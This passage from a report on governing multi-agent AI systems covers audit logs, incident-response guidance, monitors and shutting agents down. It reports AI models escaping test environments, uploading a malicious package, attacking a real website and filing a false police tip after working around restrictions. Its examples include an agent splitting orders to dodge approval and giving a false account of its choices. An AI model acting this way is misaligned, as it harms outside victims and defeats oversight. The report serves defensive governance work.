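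By the researchers' measure, agents that worked separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator. These multiples cannot be ratios of failed tasks, because the single agents failed far more than one task in 17. They are better evidence that a coordinator helps contain errors than of how many orders a company would lose. The models are about a year old, and newer ones may coordinate better. But better models will not necessarily make groups more worthwhile, because the researchers found that adding agents helped less, or even did harm, once a single agent was already fairly good at a task.

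No published standard appears to address this finding yet. A2A, Part 6 of the Chinese series and the ITU's Recommendation on interoperability cover how agents exchange messages, but a group can exchange messages correctly while its results get worse. UC Berkeley's voluntary profile comes closest, because it recommends comparing a group's results with those of single agents. NIST's planned security controls for groups of agents may help with hostile instructions, but they are not meant to measure whether a group chooses the right hinges.

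A test standard could require a laboratory to run the whole group on complete jobs, and then again with one agent deliberately giving wrong answers. The furniture maker could arrange this for its own three agents, but it would need a supplier's consent to put the supplier's agent through 300 trial purchases, and the supplier might change the agent a week later. Payment companies already offer customers a practice version of their service in which no money moves. A standard could recommend that companies that open their agents to the public offer a similar practice version.

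## Records, incidents and shutting an agent down

A group of agents that passes every trial purchase will still place some bad orders. Someone who was not there, such as an auditor, an insurer or a supplier's lawyer, will have to work out why. By the time anyone complains, the agents may be running on a newer model, so the investigator depends on a record made at the time of the order.

### What a record has to contain

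Suppose the purchasing agent buys 2,000 hinges for €1,400. The purchase seems fine until the manager learns that another supplier had offered the same hinges for €900. A complete record would contain seven kinds of entry.

| Part of the record | Entry for this order |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The manager asked for 2,000 hinges by the 20th at the lowest total cost |
| Version | The version numbers of the model, the scaffold and the company's instructions |
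| Inputs | Supplier A's email, with a price of "€45 per 100", and the text the scaffold gave the model |
| Tool calls | A saved note, "Supplier A: €45 each", then an order to Supplier B at €0.70 each |
| Permissions | Orders of up to €5,000 |
| Approvals | None, because the order was below the limit |
| Effects | Supplier B's confirmation and an invoice for €1,400 |

An investigator can start with the invoice and work backwards. The order was within the limit and needed no approval, so the fixed controls worked as designed. At €45 each, Supplier A's hinges would have cost €90,000, which would explain why the agent rejected them. But the price in the email is per hundred, so the mistake happened between the email and the saved note.

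Comparing the two versions of the email narrows down the cause further. If the text that reached the model still included "per 100", the model misread it. If the scaffold cut those words while shortening the message, the model correctly read what it received, and the company that built the agent has a bug to fix. An investigator with only the original email would blame the model in both cases.

If the record lacks version numbers, the furniture maker cannot tell whether the agent it runs today would repeat the mistake. An investigator also needs the effects of the agent's actions, because a logged request for an order does not show whether the supplier received it. For an order above €5,000, the record would also need to include the approval screen as the manager saw it, since a manager who never saw Supplier A's quote could hardly have caught the error.

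The scaffold and the tools should write this record to storage that the agent cannot alter. To reveal later tampering, each entry can include a short code calculated from the entry before it. Anyone who changes an old entry then has to recalculate every later code, and an auditor who received yesterday's last code will notice that it no longer matches. This method cannot reveal an event that the scaffold never recorded.

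### Events and explanations

An event log records what the software around the model handled, such as the input text, the tool the model requested and the result. The model's explanation of its choice is only more text from the model. An agent asked why it chose Supplier B might answer that Supplier A often delivers late. Its memory may even contain a complaint about late deliveries, but the saved note suggests that it chose on price.

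The investigator can check by replaying the decision, say 25 times with the note as the agent saved it and 25 times with the price corrected to €0.45. If the agent nearly always picks Supplier B with the wrong price and Supplier A with the right one, the price determined the choice, even if the agent gave another explanation.

The model's account is even less reliable when the model has been misinformed about its surroundings. In the four cases where an evaluation partner mistakenly connected Claude models to the internet, the models' instructions described a simulation. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. A model asked about such a run might well answer that its target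 was simulated, but a network log would show the connection to a real address.

### What records cost

Storing logs is cheap for a small company. If the purchasing agent places 2,500 orders a year with 30 tool calls each, and the scaffold saves 100 kilobytes of text per call, a year's log takes up 7.5 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

At one minute each, the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned would take one person about 4,500 working years to read. Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that leading developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to go through.

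The privacy risk of keeping logs is harder to reduce. The purchasing agent's log contains suppliers' names and private prices. A recruitment agent's log would contain a second copy of every application, including those of rejected applicants who may want their data deleted. The EU AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If a company deletes its logs after six months, a rejected applicant who first suspects discrimination a year later could find that the evidence no longer exists.

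One compromise is to keep the full text for a set period and afterwards keep only the times, tools and amounts, with a hash (a code calculated from the contents) of each deleted document. If the applicant still has the original application, the hash can prove that it is the one the agent read, but it cannot restore a document that nobody has kept. The scaffold should also remove passwords and keys before it writes any entry, because they would make the log a more valuable target for thieves than the mailbox.

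### Draft standards for logs and incident data

ISO/IEC 24970 is the main international project on logging. According to ETUC, it sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. An information model specifies what each log entry contains and how entries relate, for example by linking a tool call to the instruction that prompted it. If two suppliers of purchasing agents used the same model, an auditor could examine both logs with the same software. By December 2025 the project had reached the draft international standard stage, and a consultation was due to close on 10 February 2026.

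The European draft standard prEN 18229-1 is meant, once finished, to give providers a presumption of conformity with Article 12 of the AI Act. That article requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, partly so that people can identify substantial modifications. The draft was due to go out for public comment on 23 January 2026 as a combined text on logging, transparency and human oversight. It now covers logging alone and was still in development in October.

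Both drafts are meant to set rules for AI systems in general, so a company with an agent has to consider carefully what counts as an event. If it logged only finished outputs, the record of the hinge purchase would contain the order but not the searches, emails and saved notes that led to it. Logging every tool call would preserve those steps.

ISO/IEC 25870 is a proposed standard on incident data. After a log has recorded everything that one agent did, incident data describes a failure briefly enough for other companies to compare and count it. For the hinge order, it might include the kind of failure (a misread unit), the loss (€500) and the time before anyone noticed. If every company chooses its own categories, one will file this under "model error" and another under "overspending", and nobody will be able to add up the cases.

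### Ten practices for agent incidents

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on what to do when an agent goes beyond its task. Johnson links the guidance to disclosures the previous summer by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Many researchers at these companies think hundreds or thousands of similar escapes may have occurred.

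NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten practices in five stages. (CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and "SI" again stands for super intelligence.) The table lists the agencies' stages and practices, with added examples about a hypothetical laboratory whose test of a purchasing agent accidentally reaches a real shop.

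| Stage | Practice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and Implement Technical Controls | The laboratory limits the agent to a practice shop |
| Prepare | 2. Build Organizational and Personnel Response Readiness | Staff rehearse what to do if an order gets out |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for Unexpected Activity | Software raises an alarm when the agent contacts an unknown address |
| Detect | 4. Validate and Secure Monitors to Improve Operational Integrity | Staff plant a forbidden request to test the alarm |
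| Respond | 5. Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence | They save the agent's inputs, tool calls and network traffic |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and Shut Down Undesired Activity | They stop the agent and cancel the order |
| Recover | 7. Verify and Strengthen Containment Before Resuming SI Agent Activity | They close the route to the real shop and test the repair |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with Affected Parties | They tell the shop what happened |
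| Report | 9. Notify Government | They inform the responsible agency |
| Report | 10. Share Information Publicly | They publish an account for other laboratories |

The first practice includes ten technical recommendations. Several also appear in other security guidance, such as giving agents only the access they need and clearly stating the limits of the task in their instructions. The recommendations also include routing network access through a monitored gateway and, where possible, restricting it to a list of approved addresses (an allowlist).

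Other recommendations are more specific to capable agents. Test computers should be single-use where possible, so an agent cannot leave files for a later one to find. Organisations should look for ways an agent could keep itself running after a test, especially channels through which it could copy a model or run one unobserved. They should also design their security assuming that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in it.

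Under the second practice, organisations define what counts as an incident, score its severity and run drills. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, gives the example of a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system. The agencies also recommend working with independent auditors. According to Johnson, critics say Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR, and ask why the two companies don't use established cybersecurity firms.

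Johnson adds that the guidance warns against relying only on AI systems to monitor and restrain other AI systems, and says executives should help decide whether to pause or restart a project. The advice on monitoring conflicts with the practice Painter described, but a company could at least have people read the runs in which an agent contacted an outside system.

### Who and what the guidance covers

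The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision, but say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) notes a particular focus on models that a developer has not yet released or has tested with reduced safeguards. The furniture maker is therefore on the edge of the intended audience. It could use the advice on limited access and fast shutdown, but it has no model weights to protect.

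In a press release, the NSA (2026) goes further and strongly encourages all organisations that use such systems to adopt the practices. It also describes incidents as actions with effects in the real world, but the guidance also counts incidents that affect no one outside the organisation.

The guidance covers "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. The €1,400 order would not qualify, since it broke no rule. It would probably be an incident if the agent split an €8,000 purchase into two orders of €4,000 to avoid the manager's approval. The agencies also define a near-miss, which would include the ordering tool blocking the second order.

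An action does not count as uninstructed if an attacker directed it. If a hidden instruction in a supplier's email caused the agent to reveal prices, the leak would not be a control incident, although it could be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The distinction helps researchers count how often agents misbehave on their own. It is less useful in the first hour of an emergency, when the furniture maker knows only that the prices have leaked. The company should have a response plan that covers both kinds of incident, and it can classify the leak after examining the agent's inputs.

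The guidance leaves some questions open, including how to rate severity on a common scale. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, lists further work arising from a May meeting of more than 400 participants. NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its general guide to cybersecurity incidents, and to work on evidence collection and on how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility. Work on responsibility would help the furniture maker, which needs to know whether it or the agent's builder should warn a supplier.

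### Whether it neglects the victims

Parnes argues in an opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (3 December 2026), that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed".

The text supports this only in part. The eighth practice covers coordination with affected parties, and the second includes a channel for outsiders to report incidents. The agencies clearly considered victims, but they wrote for the organisations that run agents, not for a company whose website an agent has attacked. The practices are also voluntary, so that company cannot use them to demand an explanation. A reporting channel helps only victims who know which developer to contact, and they may not know because an agent's traffic may look like any other visitor's.

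The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation from an association of AI developers, has a similar gap. It distinguishes information sharing (a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society) from incident reporting (a formal notification to a government body). A shop that an agent has hacked might not be told through either channel, so notifying victims needs to be a separate duty.

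### The false police tip

Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

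In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* and The Business Times's *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* covered the case in October.

An allowlist that left out the police website would have prevented the tip, but an agent doing open-ended research needs to read pages nobody listed in advance. A less restrictive gateway could let the agent read any page but hold any form it tried to submit to an unfamiliar site. It would make some mistakes, because websites do not always separate reading from submitting cleanly, but it would have had a good chance of stopping this tip.

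If the tip had still gone through, the third practice, monitoring for unexpected activity, would have shortened the delay most. If the log had a separate entry for each effect on an outside system, software could list every submitted form at the end of the day. A person could then check the few that went to police forces or government agencies. The software would only need to detect whether the agent had sent something, not judge its intentions.

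Anthropic has since added a different kind of monitor, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It is a classifier that looks for models aggressively probing or escaping a test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it detects this, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This would be much faster than searching old transcripts. But it might not have caught the police tip if the agent was allowed to use the internet, because filling in a public form is not an escape.

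The reporting practices would have shortened only the time between Anthropic's discovery of the tip and its message to the police. Legal deadlines that start at discovery have the same limit. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, for example, a provider normally has at most 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it, so a company that takes seven weeks to notice an incident can still meet the deadline. The channel for outside reports would probably not have helped either, since a police force that thinks a tip is spam has little reason to look for an AI developer behind it.

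### Why ending the program is not enough

Suppose the manager notices duplicate orders on a Thursday morning and closes the purchasing agent's program. Four things can remain:

- Credentials. The agent's key still works until the company cancels it.
- Scheduled tasks. A server starts the agent every Monday at seven to check the stock, and will do so again. Many servers also restart a program automatically when it stops.
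- Sub-agents. The search agent runs as a separate program and continues to write to suppliers.
- Half-finished transactions. The agent has accepted a quote by email but has not sent the order, so the supplier is already packing the hinges.

The order of the steps matters. If the manager ends the program first, the information it held in working memory may disappear, along with the best evidence of what went wrong. If the manager copies that information first, the agent may place another order in the meantime. The furniture maker can avoid both problems by taking away the agent's ability to act before it stops the agent:

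1. Block all of the agent's tool calls at the ordering tool and the network gateway.
2. Cancel its key and permissions, including those it passed to sub-agents.
3. Switch off the Monday task and any automatic restart.
4. Copy the agent's current inputs, memory and logs.
5. End the agent's program and those of its sub-agents.
6. List every open quote, order and payment, and have a person complete or reverse each one.
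7. Try to place an order with the old key, and check again after seven on Monday.

Step 6 may take days. The company can apologise to the supplier and withdraw its acceptance, but it may still owe money for hinges that have already left the warehouse. An agent's builder can make this step easier by defining a reversing action for each tool in advance, such as a cancellation for an order or a refund request for a payment, although some actions, such as revealing a price, can't be reversed.

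An agent can't be shut down quickly if nobody knows what it is connected to. Saul (2026), who manages the team that handles customers' security incidents at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to catalogue their systems' keys, service accounts and delegation tokens before an incident. He also advises them to prepare a decision tree that covers what they can isolate without stopping production and the consequences of doing nothing. If the furniture maker isolates its agent, the manager has to order hinges by hand, which is fine for a week if the manager still has the suppliers' addresses.

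### The Australian decommissioning criteria

When agencies retire an AI system for good, criterion 147 of the Australian Government's AI technical standard requires them to securely decommission or repurpose all computing resources dedicated to it, including shared components. The addendum on agentic AI also requires them to securely shut down each agent's processes, decommission the data or memory specific to it, and remove or repurpose the tools, logs and other resources that only it used.

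The requirement on memory is easy to overlook. If a department replaced its purchasing agent but kept the old agent's notes, the new agent might start with a year of complaints about suppliers, including some that the old agent had misunderstood. The option to repurpose is also sensible, because a manager may still need the ordering tool after the agent is shut down.

The additions do not mention half-finished transactions, and they cover credentials and scheduled tasks only if an agency counts them as resources unique to the agent. An agency could therefore shut down every process, erase the agent's memory and still leave a supplier waiting for payment. Listing all three by name would take one more line.

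The wording on logs needs more care. If an agency removed an agent's logs on the day it shut the agent down, it would destroy the evidence needed to assess any later complaint, such as a supplier's claim that the agent had promised a second order. The word "repurposed" allows a better solution, in which the agency moves the logs to an archive that the agent's successor cannot reach and deletes them when the retention period ends.
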